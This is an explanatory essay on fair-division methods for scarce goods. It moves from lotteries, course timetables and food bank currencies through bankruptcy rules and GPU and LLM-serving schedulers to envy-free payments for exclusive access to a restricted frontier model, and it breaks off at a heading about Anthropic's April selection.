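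Suppose each castaway has 100 clamshells, and one in ten of them has a condition that costs 50 to manage. Full insurance costs each person 5. Those with the condition receive 50, spend it on care and have 95 left, the same as everyone else.

If the condition costs 500 clamshells to manage, full insurance takes 50 from everyone, half of what they own. The average person might choose to pay only 20, for 200 in cover. Someone with the condition would then have 100 − 20 + 200 = 280, far short of 500. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being Fall 2022* (2022) raises the objection that the average policy may not meet a disabled person's needs. It also objects that nobody actually chose the policy, so it is unclear why a hypothetical choice should settle what people get.

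Dworkin refused to let the castaways bid for each other's labour because a gifted surgeon's time would be so expensive that she would have to work long hours just to pay for her own leisure. He thought this would enslave the talented. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues that his refusal departs from the envy test and leaves an inequality between the talented and the untalented that egalitarians can't justify.

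### Buying chances instead of things

An indivisible asset can't be cut up, but the chance of getting it can. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, used this to turn equal budgets into a practical procedure:

1. Everyone gets a budget of artificial money and reports how much they value each position.
2. A computer finds prices for chances of each position, so that a 40% chance costs 40% of the full price.
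3. It buys each person the best combination of chances they can afford, with the chances adding up to 100%.
4. A single lottery assigns the positions with exactly those chances.

One of their examples has three people and three positions, which we can think of as the first, second and third months of exclusive use of a model. Two of the people value the months at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. If they choose in random order, everyone takes the earliest month left, so each person has an equal chance of getting each month. The average value is about 36.7 for each of the first two people and 60 for the third.

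All three do better if the third claimant takes the second month for certain and the other two toss a coin for the first. Their averages rise to 50, 50 and 80. Giving each claimant one token produces this result at prices of 2, 1 and 0 tokens. The first two claimants each buy a 50% chance of the first month, and the third spends its token on the second month. Nobody envies anyone before the coin toss, but the loser gets nothing of value.

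Hylland and Zeckhauser take it as given that organisations often reject money because the loss of fairness seems greater than the gain in efficiency. They note that few university faculties would let wealthy members buy their way out of committee work. They don't argue that money should be ruled out.

Their procedure gives people good reason to be honest only if there are many participants for each position. In another of their three-person examples, one person raises their average from 53.3 to 55 by overstating the value of the second position. In a similar example with 81 people, the corresponding person would lose by lying. They also assume that people care only about their own position. Both conditions are hard to meet when the claimants to a frontier model are few, powerful and afraid of each other.

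### Course timetables

Students need several courses that fit together, so a separate lottery for each one is of little use to them. In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Budish (2011) addresses this by giving students very slightly unequal budgets.

Small random differences in budgets help because they break ties that no price could break if budgets were equal. Suppose two students want the last seat in a course and each has 100 tokens. At any price up to 100, both try to buy it, and above 100 neither can. If one student has 101 tokens instead, a price of 101 sells the seat to that student alone.

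The market still clears only approximately. Budish, Cachon and colleagues calculate in *Course Match* (2017) that with 300 courses and up to eight per student, the guarantee would allow every course to be two seats over or under capacity. A student may still envy another's timetable, but removing one course from that timetable would end the envy.

The Wharton School, which has about 1,700 MBA students, has used a version of this method since 2013. Budish and colleagues added steps that remove any overbooking and then fill empty seats. Wharton's earlier system, an auction, also used artificial money, so the comparison below shows the effect of changing the method, not of introducing a special currency.

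| | Old auction | Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, autumn | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, spring | 54% | 32% |
| Inequality among second-years (Gini index), autumn | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Inequality among second-years (Gini index), spring | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Students satisfied with their own timetable | 45% | 64% |
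| Students who found the system fair | 28% | 65% |

The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone's timetable has the same total price, to 1, when one student has everything. The figures come from different years and different students. They also don't measure envy directly, because bids in the old auction didn't reveal what students really wanted.

Under the old system, students had to guess prices before bidding, and a bad guess could leave them with plenty of tokens and no course. Course Match finds the prices first, then spends the tokens for them. This only works if students can describe their preferences. Budish and Kessler (2017), in *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?*, found in an experiment that students could do so accurately enough to benefit, although their mistakes did noticeable harm. Wharton adopted the system because of the experiment.

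Honest reporting is also less reliably the best strategy than the theory for very large markets suggests. According to *Further progress on course allocation, by Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang* (2023), students in groups of realistic size can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, though profitable lies are hard to find and the problem seems fixable.

### Food banks

The best evidence on a currency used by organisations rather than individuals comes from Feeding America, a US charity that supplies more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, recalls that the charity offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

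The charity now gives food banks a currency called shares, in proportion to the need in their areas. The food banks bid for truckloads in sealed auctions twice a day, and every night the charity redistributes the shares they spent, again according to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. Bids can also be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load nobody wants.

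These budgets are deliberately unequal, so a claimant with less to spend may envy one with more. The reverse can't happen when everyone faces the same prices, because the claimant with more could have bought the same things. Whether this envy is unfair depends on whether the charity has measured need correctly.

The bids revealed differences the charity could not have guessed. Food banks could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal, mostly because they already had so much produce. Food banks with good supplies of their own bought less or saved their shares. In Prendergast's comparison, the other food banks got 66% more of the cheaper food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the queue.

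In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million on transport. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. Small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little nutritional loss.

The estimated benefit depends on the model. *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design* (Altmann, 2023) put it at the equivalent of 17.1% more food. A later version, *Choice by Design*, raised the figure to 32.7% and estimated that on average 87.9% of food banks were better off. About 48% of that gain came from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time, and 36% from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load. Much of the improvement might therefore be possible without a currency.

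Bidding doesn't increase the supply of scarce goods. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a Missouri food bank that wanted baby formula during a government shutdown. It lost the formula to a New York food bank that bid 40,000 shares, more than Missouri's entire balance, but won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

### When there is only one thing to buy

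Prendergast thinks the system works partly because over a million pounds of food arrive every day and the food banks expect to keep bidding indefinitely. A food bank that is outbid one day can spend its shares the next day.

When there is only one model to allocate, the tokens have no other use. If the company, the army and the ministry each have 100 tokens, all three bid 100, although one values the model three times as much as another. Both procedures then amount to the plain lottery. Under Hylland and Zeckhauser's, each bidder buys a one-third chance, and under Budish's, the model goes to whoever happened to get the slightly larger budget.

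A second asset can fix this if it is valuable enough. Suppose only the company and the ministry are left to divide the model and 100 units of compute. The company values the model at 90 and each unit of compute at 0.3, while the ministry values them at 30 and 0.5. If the model is priced at 100 tokens and each unit at 1, the company buys the model and the ministry buys all the compute, which is worth 50 to it. Neither envies the other. But if there are only 50 units, they are worth 25 to the ministry, so it wants the model too, and no prices clear the market.

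Future models could also serve as the alternative. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method for this. Each claimant gets tokens in proportion to its share of the claims and to the number of rounds, spends them in an auction each round, and must stop bidding when its balance runs too low. For frontier models, claimants would have to trust that later models will arrive and that whoever controls them will still accept the tokens. A claimant who expects the first model to bring a lasting advantage would spend all its tokens on that model immediately.

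Allowing winners to resell the model for cash avoids some waste but makes wealth matter again. Suppose the three original claimants hold an equal lottery, and the company can buy the model for 75 if either of the others wins. The army and the ministry each have a one-third chance of receiving 75, which averages 25. The company gets 90 if it wins and 90 − 75 = 15 if it has to buy, which averages 40. All three would get the same amounts with certainty if the company took the model and paid the others 25 each.

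The lottery with resale is a worse way to get the model to the company, because it leaves at least one of the three claimants with nothing and the company may need 75 in cash instead of 50. If the company can't raise the money, the model stays with a claimant who values it less.

Letting claimants sell their tokens causes the same trouble earlier, because the richest can buy up the others' tokens before the auction. Feeding America doesn't let food banks sell their shares for cash because it feared that a market in real money would favour those best at raising funds.

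## How is computing power shared when requests exceed supply?

Many shared computing clusters allocate compute without cash, lotteries or a special currency. Users say how much they need, and when the requests exceed what the cluster has, the operator cuts them according to a rule. Economists call this a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, because courts face the same question when an estate can't cover its debts.

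### Three requests for 200 processors

Suppose three laboratories have equal rights to 200 processors and request 100, 200 and 300. The proportional rule gives each laboratory the same fraction of its request, here a third. The equal-awards rule gives each laboratory the same number of processors, but never more than it requested. The equal-losses rule reduces each request by the same number of processors, but never below zero.

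A fourth rule comes from the Talmud, which discusses two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half to the first, so only the other half is in dispute. They split that half equally, so the first person gets three quarters of the garment and the second gets one quarter.

The Talmud also considers debts of 100, 200 and 300. It awards the creditors 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200 but doesn't state a general rule, and the numbers puzzled scholars for centuries. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) showed that they follow from the garment case. Any two creditors divide their combined share as the two people divide the garment. For example, the first two creditors receive 125 between them. The first is owed only 100 and so concedes 25, the second concedes nothing, and they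 split the remaining 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75. The paper also proves that for any set of debts, exactly one division splits every pair's combined share this way.

When the estate is no more than half of the total claims, the Talmud rule divides it equally, except that no one receives more than half of their claim. When the estate is larger, the rule divides the losses equally, except that no one loses more than half of their claim. Aumann and Maschler suggest that the rule switches because people who get less than half of what they are owed think about what they receive, while people who get more than half think about what they lose.

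| Rule | Requested 100 | Requested 200 | Requested 300 | First laboratory's award if it asks for 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 75 |
| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Contested garment | 50 | 75 | 75 | 66.7 |

Only the equal-awards rule is envy-free here. The first laboratory would rather have 75 processors than 50, and would much rather have 100 than 33.3. Whenever spare processors do no harm, anyone who gets less than they asked for envies anyone with more. An envy-free division must therefore give the same number to every claimant whose request the operator cuts, and no more than that to anyone else.

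The other rules make more sense for debts than for computing requests. Aumann and Maschler's creditors all have valid claims, and someone who lent 300 has more to lose than someone who lent 100. But a request for 300 processors shows only that a laboratory wants 300. As with Knaster's sealed bids, wanting more is a weak reason for a larger share when claims are equal.

### Asking for more than you need

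The last column of the table shows what the first laboratory gets if it asks for 300 processors instead of 100. Its award more than doubles under the proportional rule, rises from 0 to 100 under equal losses, and rises by 16.7 under the contested-garment rule. It gains nothing only under equal awards.

If claimants can exaggerate without penalty, everyone may end up with the same award whatever the rule. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes a 2012 result by Ashlagi and colleagues about claimants who choose their own claims up to a common limit. Under a broad class of rules, every equilibrium gives each claimant an equal share of the estate, or the limit if that is smaller. In this example, everyone would ask for far more than they need and get 66.7 processors, so the operator would not learn who could manage with fewer.

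*The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) assumes that each claimant has an ideal amount and becomes worse off the further they get from it in either direction. It proves that only one rule is then efficient, treats claimants alike regardless of their names, and ensures that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. When requests exceed supply, this "uniform rule" is the equal-awards rule. The theorem also holds if we replace equal treatment with envy-freeness.

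Under this rule, a laboratory can't gain by misstating how much computing power it wants. If it wants less than the cap, it already gets the full amount. A laboratory at the cap can't raise the cap by asking for more, and asking for less than the cap would only reduce its award. Serving laboratories in a fixed order also gives them no reason to misstate their requests, but the last in line may get nothing.

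The theorem depends on users gaining nothing from processors beyond those they need. Suppose the first laboratory needs only 30. Honest requests of 30, 200 and 300 then produce awards of 30, 85 and 85. If the first laboratory can rent out idle processors, it will ask for at least 66.7 and receive 36.7 more than it needs. A ban on resale therefore helps keep requests honest.

Zumer and colleagues study claimants who always want more, and ask how much effort it must take to support a claim for them to stay honest. Supporting a true claim takes some effort, and supporting a false one takes at least as much. Claimants do best by being honest when proving a true unit takes no more effort than the smallest gain it can bring is worth, and faking a unit takes at least as much effort as the largest gain is worth. The equal-awards rule makes these conditions hard to meet. A small claimant gains a full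 processor for each extra one they request, while a claimant at the cap gains nothing. Honesty therefore requires that true claims take no effort to prove and that faking each processor takes effort worth at least a full processor. The proportional rule has the same requirements.

For N claimants, Zumer and colleagues find that another rule keeps claimants honest under the widest range of costs. It follows equal awards until everyone has 1/N of their claim, then switches to equal losses. For two claimants, it is the contested-garment rule. With three laboratories, it keeps them honest if proving a genuine need for a processor costs at most a third of the processor's value and faking a need costs at least two thirds. A cluster operator could raise the cost of false requests by charging laboratories for time they reserve but don't use.

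A claimant can also cheat by posing as several. If the third laboratory splits its request for 300 into three requests for 100 under different names, there are five claimants, and equal awards gives each 40. The laboratory gets 120 instead of 66.7. Under the proportional rule it gets 100 either way. Zumer and colleagues credit Barry O'Neill with proving in 1982 that, given some basic conditions, only the proportional rule is immune to both splitting and merging claims. The proportional rule therefore suits an operator who can check claimants' needs but not their identities. Equal awards is a better fit when the operator can check only identities.

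### Unequal entitlements

Users of a shared cluster often have unequal rights to it, perhaps because one of them paid for more of the machines. The usual approach is to give each user i a weight wᵢ and to adjust the envy test. *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016) sets out the weighted version, which in the notation used earlier is

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ((wᵢ/wⱼ) × Aⱼ)

Before comparing another user's share with their own, each user multiplies it by their own weight divided by the other user's weight. Suppose the third laboratory paid for half of the cluster and the other two paid for a quarter each, so the weights are 1, 1 and 2. Awards of 50, 50 and 100 processors are then envy-free, because half of the third laboratory's 100 equals the first laboratory's 50. If the third laboratory needs only 60 processors, the others can have 70 each.

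The weighted test can't show that the weights are right. Weights based on payment may favour the richest users, while Feeding America, the food charity, bases its budgets on need.

### Processors and memory together

Different computing jobs need memory and processors in different proportions. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah explain in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (2015) that two widely used systems, Hadoop and Dryad, handed out "slots" containing fixed amounts of each resource. This wastes a lot when one user needs mostly memory and another needs mostly processors.

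Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a better method in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). A user's dominant resource is the one their tasks use most, measured as a fraction of the total supply. The method gives every user the same share of their dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

Parkes and colleagues work through an example with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is dominant. Each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so processors are dominant. If they run y and z tasks, the conditions are

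- y + 3z ≤ 9 (processors)
- 4y + z ≤ 18 (memory)
- 2y/9 = z/3 (equal dominant shares)

The third condition means z = 2y/3. Putting this into the first gives 3y ≤ 9, so y = 3 and z = 2. The first user gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and the second gets 6 processors and 2 GB. Each user has two thirds of their dominant resource. All the processors are busy, and 4 GB of memory is left over.

This division has four useful properties:

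- **Better than an equal split.** With half of everything, the users could run 2.25 and 1.5 tasks. Both do a third better here.
- **No envy.** With the other's share, the first user could run only half a task and the second only one. In general, nobody holds more than two thirds of any resource, and everyone already has two thirds of the one they need most.
- **Efficiency.** Neither user can run more tasks unless the other runs fewer, because both need processors and none are free.
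- **Honesty.** If the first user claims to need 2 processors per task, the common dominant share falls to a half. The first user then gets 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for only 2.25 tasks.

These guarantees require that tasks use resources in fixed proportions and that half a task is worth half as much as a whole one. Parkes and colleagues extend them to users with unequal weights and to users who don't need every resource. They also show that groups can't gain by lying together. In a version for demands that change over time, no user ever prefers another's total so far, after adjusting for weights, according to *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021).

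Metin (2025) objects in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* that users can get more resources by inflating their demands, and proposes an algorithm that favours small demands. This may not contradict the original theorem, which is about completed tasks, not resources received. In the example, the user who lied got 4.5 processors instead of 3 but finished less work. As with the uniform rule, lying would become attractive if the user could rent out the extra processors.

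The method is in use today. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) describes it as the theoretical basis for fair sharing in Kueue, a program that manages job queues on shared clusters.

### How much total output does fairness cost?

Equal dominant shares can produce much less than the most productive division. If we measure each user's output by the fraction of their dominant resource they can use, Dominant Resource Fairness may achieve only about 1/m of the highest possible total when there are m resources. Parkes and colleagues show that no other method can guarantee more if it does even one of three things: prevents envy, gives users no reason to lie about their needs, or leaves every user at least as well off as an equal split would.

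The highest possible total is a harsh standard for judging methods, because reaching it may require a very unfair division. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) compares methods with the highest total possible when the division must be envy-free and give everyone at least as much as an equal split. In one example, three users share two resources, which they need in the proportions 1 to 2/5, 1 to 1/5, and 1/5 to 1. Dominant Resource Fairness gives each user 45% of their dominant resource, for a total of 1.36, and leaves over a quarter of the second resource idle. Shares of 33%, 51% and 76% would use everything and raise the total to 1.61 without causing envy, but the first user's output would be over a quarter lower than under Dominant Resource Fairness.

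For two resources, Lou and Luo construct an honest, efficient and envy-free method that comes very close to the best fair total, which is at most 1% higher with 100 users. They prove that with three or more resources, no honest method that guarantees everyone the equivalent of an equal split can come this close. In the worst case, the best fair total can be m times as large as the method's total, where m is the number of resources, and adding randomness doesn't help.

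AI clusters usually share at least chips, memory and network capacity, so the negative result applies to them. But it is a worst-case result, and real workloads may be much easier. An operator who measures what each job uses also has less need for a method that relies on honest reports.

### Chips that are faster for some users

Dominant Resource Fairness assumes that users can't replace one resource with another. Faster and slower AI chips are substitutes, because a training job can run on either. How much a job gains from the faster chip depends on the job. In *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Mo, Xu and Lau (2024) found that switching from the slower to the faster of two chips made one image model run 1.39 times as fast and a language model 2.15 times as fast.

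In one example from the paper on the OEF scheduler, two users share a slow chip and a fast chip. The first user's work runs twice as fast on the fast chip as on the slow one, and the second user's runs five times as fast. Giving each user half of each chip is envy-free and gives neither a reason to lie about their speedup, but it wastes the second user's larger speedup. OEF's cooperative mode finds the most productive envy-free division, which gives the first user the slow chip and a quarter of the fast one, and the second user the rest of the fast one.

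| Division | First user's output | Second user's output | Total | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each chip | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| OEF, cooperative mode | 1.5 | 3.75 | 5.25 | Yes |
| Same mode, after the first user lies | 1.75 | 3.13 | 4.88 | Yes |
| OEF, non-cooperative mode | 2.14 | 2.14 | 4.29 | No |

In the third row, the first user claims that the fast chip quadruples their speed. OEF then has to give that user more of the fast chip so that they don't envy the other user. Mo and colleagues prove that no method can always find the most productive envy-free division and also give users no reason to lie.

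The non-cooperative mode discourages exaggeration by giving every user the same output relative to their own speed on the slow chip. This guarantees equitability but not envy-freeness. In the example, the second user gets 2.14 but would get 3.86 with the first user's share. The mode can also reduce total output, which in the example is lower than if the users had simply split both chips.

The protection against lying also covers only overstated speedups, because Mo and colleagues define honesty as having no reason to overstate. If the second user reports a speedup of 2.1 instead of 5, equalizing reported output requires giving that user about 73% of the fast chip, which raises their true output from 2.14 to 3.66. OEF measures speeds with short test runs, which makes lying harder, but users choose which job to test.

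Mo and colleagues tested OEF on 24 chips of three types, with 20 users. In cooperative mode, it completed up to 32% more training work than the earlier schedulers Gavel and Gandiva-fair. About 20 percentage points of this gain came from how OEF divided the chips, and the rest came from better placement of jobs on machines. In non-cooperative mode, the gain was at most 10%.

### Jobs that can't be split

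If each of the three laboratories has a job that needs exactly 100 processors, equal awards of 66.7 are useless to all of them. The cluster can run two of the jobs and leave one laboratory envious, or run nothing. Parkes and colleagues therefore use a weaker test. One user may envy another's share, but the envy must disappear once we remove from that share enough resources to run one of the envious user's tasks. Running two jobs passes this test.

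Even the weaker envy test conflicts with guaranteeing honesty if the operator also wants efficiency. The method proposed by Parkes and colleagues gives up that guarantee. It hands out resources one task at a time, at each step keeping the largest share of any resource that anyone holds as small as possible. The result is efficient, passes the weaker envy test and leaves everyone at least as well off as an equal split would.

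Allocating over several rounds can correct much of the remaining unfairness. OEF records how far each user has fallen below their ideal share and adds the shortfall to their share in the next round. A user whose share is too small to run anything gets nothing in that round, but the shortfall accumulates until it is enough to run a whole job. This works for a series of training jobs, but not for one urgent job that loses value while it waits.

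Whole machines create a related problem when recipients have limited room for them. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Fair Allocations under Budget Constraints*, use the example of dividing artworks among museums with limited space. The same model would fit server racks going to universities with limited electricity. The test for envy would compare a university's share only with the parts of another's share that it could power. If all recipients agree on what each item is worth, there is always a division in which removing two items ends any such envy. Their method finds one by repeatedly letting the recipient with the least value so far take the item that still fits and has the most value per unit of space.

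### Idle chips and long queues

A cluster can have queues and idle chips at the same time. In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) monitored a university cluster of 219 AI chips for a week. The chips' computing units were busy only 19.8% of the time on average, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than most of them took to run. The cluster gave 12 groups fixed monthly quotas, which they used up in bursts. Their chips then sat idle while other groups waited.

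Simple queueing rules can leave chips idle while jobs wait. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) compared several of these rules on 1,000 AI jobs and 64 chips. Serving jobs in order of arrival, or shortest first, kept only 45–67% of the capacity in use. Under some of the rules, as many as 156 jobs waited more than half an hour. More flexible schedulers cut the number of long waits by about 90%.

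DeepShare lets groups borrow each other's idle quotas and takes the chips back when their owners need them. To decide who should recover chips first, it calculates for each group

chips received / min(quota, chips requested)

Suppose a group has a quota of 40 chips and holds 30. If it needs 40, its score is 0.75. Asking for 400 doesn't lower the score, so the group gains no priority by requesting more than its quota. It can still gain priority by exaggerating within its quota. If it needs 20 chips and has 15, its score is 0.75, but submitting dummy jobs for another 20 chips lowers the score to 0.375.

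Wang and colleagues replayed 3,200 jobs from the university cluster in a simulation:

| Method | Average score | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, in order of arrival | 1.00 | 27 hours |
| Tiresias, an earlier scheduler | 0.15 | 24 hours |
| What actually happened | 0.75 | 74 minutes |
| DeepShare | 1.00 | 19 minutes |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm from fixed quotas, since the real cluster also had quotas and its users waited a small fraction of that time. The gains were smaller in a test on real hardware, with 50 jobs on 16 chips. DeepShare reduced the average wait from 691 seconds under fixed quotas to 233 seconds when both systems could run two jobs on one chip. The average time from submission to completion fell by 34%.

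Wang and colleagues also ran DeepShare without the fairness score. The chips stayed about as busy, but the groups received at least 95% of what they were due only about 66% of the time, down from 92%. In that test, protecting the groups' quotas barely reduced total use.

### Many users of one language model

When many people use the same language model, the operator has to choose whose request to process next, often thousands of times an hour. Requests vary widely in size, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. If the operator serves requests in order of arrival, a user who sends a short request just after someone else sends 100 long ones has to wait for all 100.

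The Virtual Token Counter is a common remedy. As *Equinox* (2025) explains, it adds up the tokens (short pieces of text) that each user has sent and received, and serves the user with the lowest total next. In effect, this applies the equal-awards rule continuously, so light users get what they ask for and heavy users share the rest. It also has that rule's weakness, because a user can get a larger share by opening a second account with its own counter.

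Tokens are an imperfect measure of what users receive. A model can read many input tokens at once but usually writes its answer one token at a time, so two users with equal totals may have used very different amounts of chip time. *Equinox* keeps two counters for each user, one for the service the user experiences and one for the resources the operator uses. Both need predictions, because requests must be scheduled before the answer's length is known.

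For image models, *ServerlessT2I* (2026) counts the chip time each user's requests take, including time spent loading the model and moving data. It first records an estimate based on past measurements, then corrects it when the request finishes. Users who have received less chip time go first, with some leeway for the scheduler to choose an efficient order.

If several requests begin with the same long document, the server can process the document once and reuse the result. Serving those requests first increases total output, but *Fairway* (2026) points out that a request with nothing to reuse may wait indefinitely as newer requests keep overtaking it. Limiting the waiting time or the number of requests served first doesn't fully solve this, because one request may require tens of tokens of new work and another thousands. *Fairway* therefore argues for measuring fairness by the amount of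 work.

*Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) combines reuse of earlier computation with fairness between users. Its method processed up to 2.87 times as much as the Virtual Token Counter, which ignores reuse. Compared with Preble, a scheduler that favours reuse, it cut delays by a factor of up to 7.18 for users affected by others' heavy use. Typical gains are presumably smaller than these maximums.

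Servers also process requests in batches, and a short request can share a batch with a very long one. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) sets a limit on how much the resource use of requests in the same batch may differ. Starting the longest jobs first always keeps batches within the limit. A second method also inserts some short jobs to get more done within the same limit.

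AI agents make the problem harder, because one task may involve a long series of requests. *SAGA* (2026) schedules each task as a whole. With ten users, some heavier than others, it finished 99.2% of tasks within 1.5 times their expected duration, compared with 67.3% for vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Light users gained most, with the share of their tasks finished within that limit rising from 43.2% under vLLM to 98.7% under SAGA. Under vLLM, the slowest 1% of their tasks took at least 12.4 times as long as expected.

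A light user in that experiment would have had good reason to complain about vLLM. Much of the harm came from other people's use, which makes it an externality, a loss that one claimant's use causes to others. The complaint isn't quite envy in the formal sense, because the envy test compares the shares that users hold, and heavy users' requests, though more numerous, may have been just as slow.

### Public research machines

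A funding body or panel usually decides which projects may use a publicly funded research computer, and for how long, before their jobs enter the queue. In the US, the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme gives approved projects credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines. Larger awards require more detailed applications. The UK's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, takes applications for chip-hours. The EU's EuroHPC programme issues calls for proposals, and experts review the largest proposals.

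Weighted entitlements are common on jointly funded machines. On LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, half the computing time belongs to the European programme, and the other half is divided among the countries that helped pay for the machine, according to their contributions. A researcher in a country that contributed little can therefore have a worse chance of getting time than an equally good researcher elsewhere, even though each country receives the share it is entitled to.

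When projects request more computing power than is available, a panel can cut all the awards by the same percentage or fund the best projects in full and reject the rest. Equal percentage cuts follow the proportional rule, so applicants who expect to get a third of what they request have a reason to request three times what they need. Funding fewer projects in full keeps large jobs intact, but projects just below the cutoff get nothing. The rejected applicants may well prefer a winner's share, but a panel that ranks projects by merit has decided that their claims weren't equal.

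Researchers who already have time on a machine still compete for a place in its queue. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a roadmap for sharing research computers across institutions, considers giving priority to jobs that would lose the most value by waiting. It warns that users will exaggerate the urgency if they declare it themselves, and suggests bonus credits for those whose estimates turn out to be accurate. Users would then lose something by giving a false estimate, as in Zumer and colleagues' model. Setting priority by users' records would put newcomers at a disadvantage, so the roadmap also proposes a trial environment or a grace period for them.

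## Who got access to a restricted frontier model in 2026, and was the division fair?

Exclusive access to a model can hurt those left out far more than heavy users hurt light users by slowing down a shared one. A firm may lose customers to a competitor that has the model, and a state may fear what a rival will do with it. Claimants then bid partly to use the model and partly to keep it from rivals.

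Dividing access to frontier models fairly became a practical problem in 2026, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to organisations it had chosen. By the summer, the US government had a large say in which organisations got access.

### What rivalry does to the fair payment

Suppose two firms have equal claims to exclusive access. The firm that gets it gains 10 and the other loses 8 (the numbers are invented). If the holder pays the other firm t, the holder is left with 10 − t and the other firm with t − 8. The firms are alike, so one will want to swap places unless these amounts are equal. They are equal when t = 9, which leaves each firm with 1. If the firm without access lost nothing, t would be 5 and each firm would end up with 5.

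If access is worth v to a firm and being left out costs it e, the firm would pay up to v + e to have the model itself rather than see its rival get it. The envy-free payment is half of that, or (v + e)/2. Here v + e is 18, so the payment is 9.

This calculation uses Foley's version of the envy test, in which firms that swap places also swap the loss. It is a better test for rivals than Varian's narrower version, which ignores the loss. A payment of 5 would pass Varian's test, even though it leaves the excluded firm 3 worse off than if nobody had the model, while the holder is 5 better off.

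| Effect on the firm without access | Envy-free payment | Each firm ends up with | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Loses 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Loses 12 | 11 | −1 | −2 |

If the loss is 12, a payment of 11 still removes all envy, but both firms are worse off than if nobody had the model. Releasing the model to only one firm, whichever it is, lowers the total value, so withholding it from both is better.

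The firm without access can also gain, for example if the holder uses the model to repair software that both firms run. The more that firm gains, the less the holder owes it.

When the firms differ, what each would lose from its rival's access matters as much as what it would gain from its own. Suppose firm A would gain 10 from access and lose 2 if B had it, while firm B would gain 6 and lose 12 if A had it. A would gain more from the model, but an envy-free division gives it to B, which pays A between 6 and 9. This division also has the higher total value, 6 − 2 = 4, compared with 10 − 12 = −2 if A had the model.

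With three claimants, fair payments may not exist, depending on who fears whom. Suppose each of three states values the model at 10. A loses 8 if B has it, B loses 8 if C has it, and C loses 8 if A has it. If A holds the model and pays the others t each, C wants to change places with A unless t is at least 6. But A wants to change places with C if t is more than 3.33, because A loses nothing if C has it. The same conflict arises if B or C holds the model, and outside money doesn't resolve it.

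### Charging claimants for a rival's absence

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) is the standard analysis of such sales. It opens with the example of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would buy them. In effect, Ukraine earned money by not selling them. It agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in US economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling nuclear weapons.

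Jehiel and colleagues work out how a seller can earn the most when each buyer's loss depends on who else gets the object. The seller threatens to sell to a buyer's most feared rival if that buyer refuses to take part. In the two-firm example with a loss of 8, the winner pays 18 for a model worth 10 to it and the loser pays nothing, so both end up at −8. With a loss of 12, the seller earns 24 by keeping the model and charging each firm 12 for not selling it to the other, compared with 22 from selling it.

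Neither firm envies the other in either case, because both end up equally badly off. Both outcomes also maximise total value, counting the seller's revenue. Yet both firms would prefer that the model had never existed. So comparing the buyers with each other can't show whether a division is fair if the developer is also a party and sets the terms.

Both firms would be better off if neither took part, but each could then gain by buying the model cheaply. The threat also works only if the seller can commit to its rules in advance.

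Auctions also work less well when the seller doesn't know how much harm each buyer would cause. Buyers bid based on what they would gain and what they fear from others, so their bids leave out the harm others fear from them. Jehiel and colleagues show that a seller who wants the most revenue may then sell the object when keeping it would be better for everyone, or keep it when selling it would do good. This is a strong reason to vet applicants for a dangerous model instead of selling access to the highest bidder.

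### April: Anthropic chooses the members

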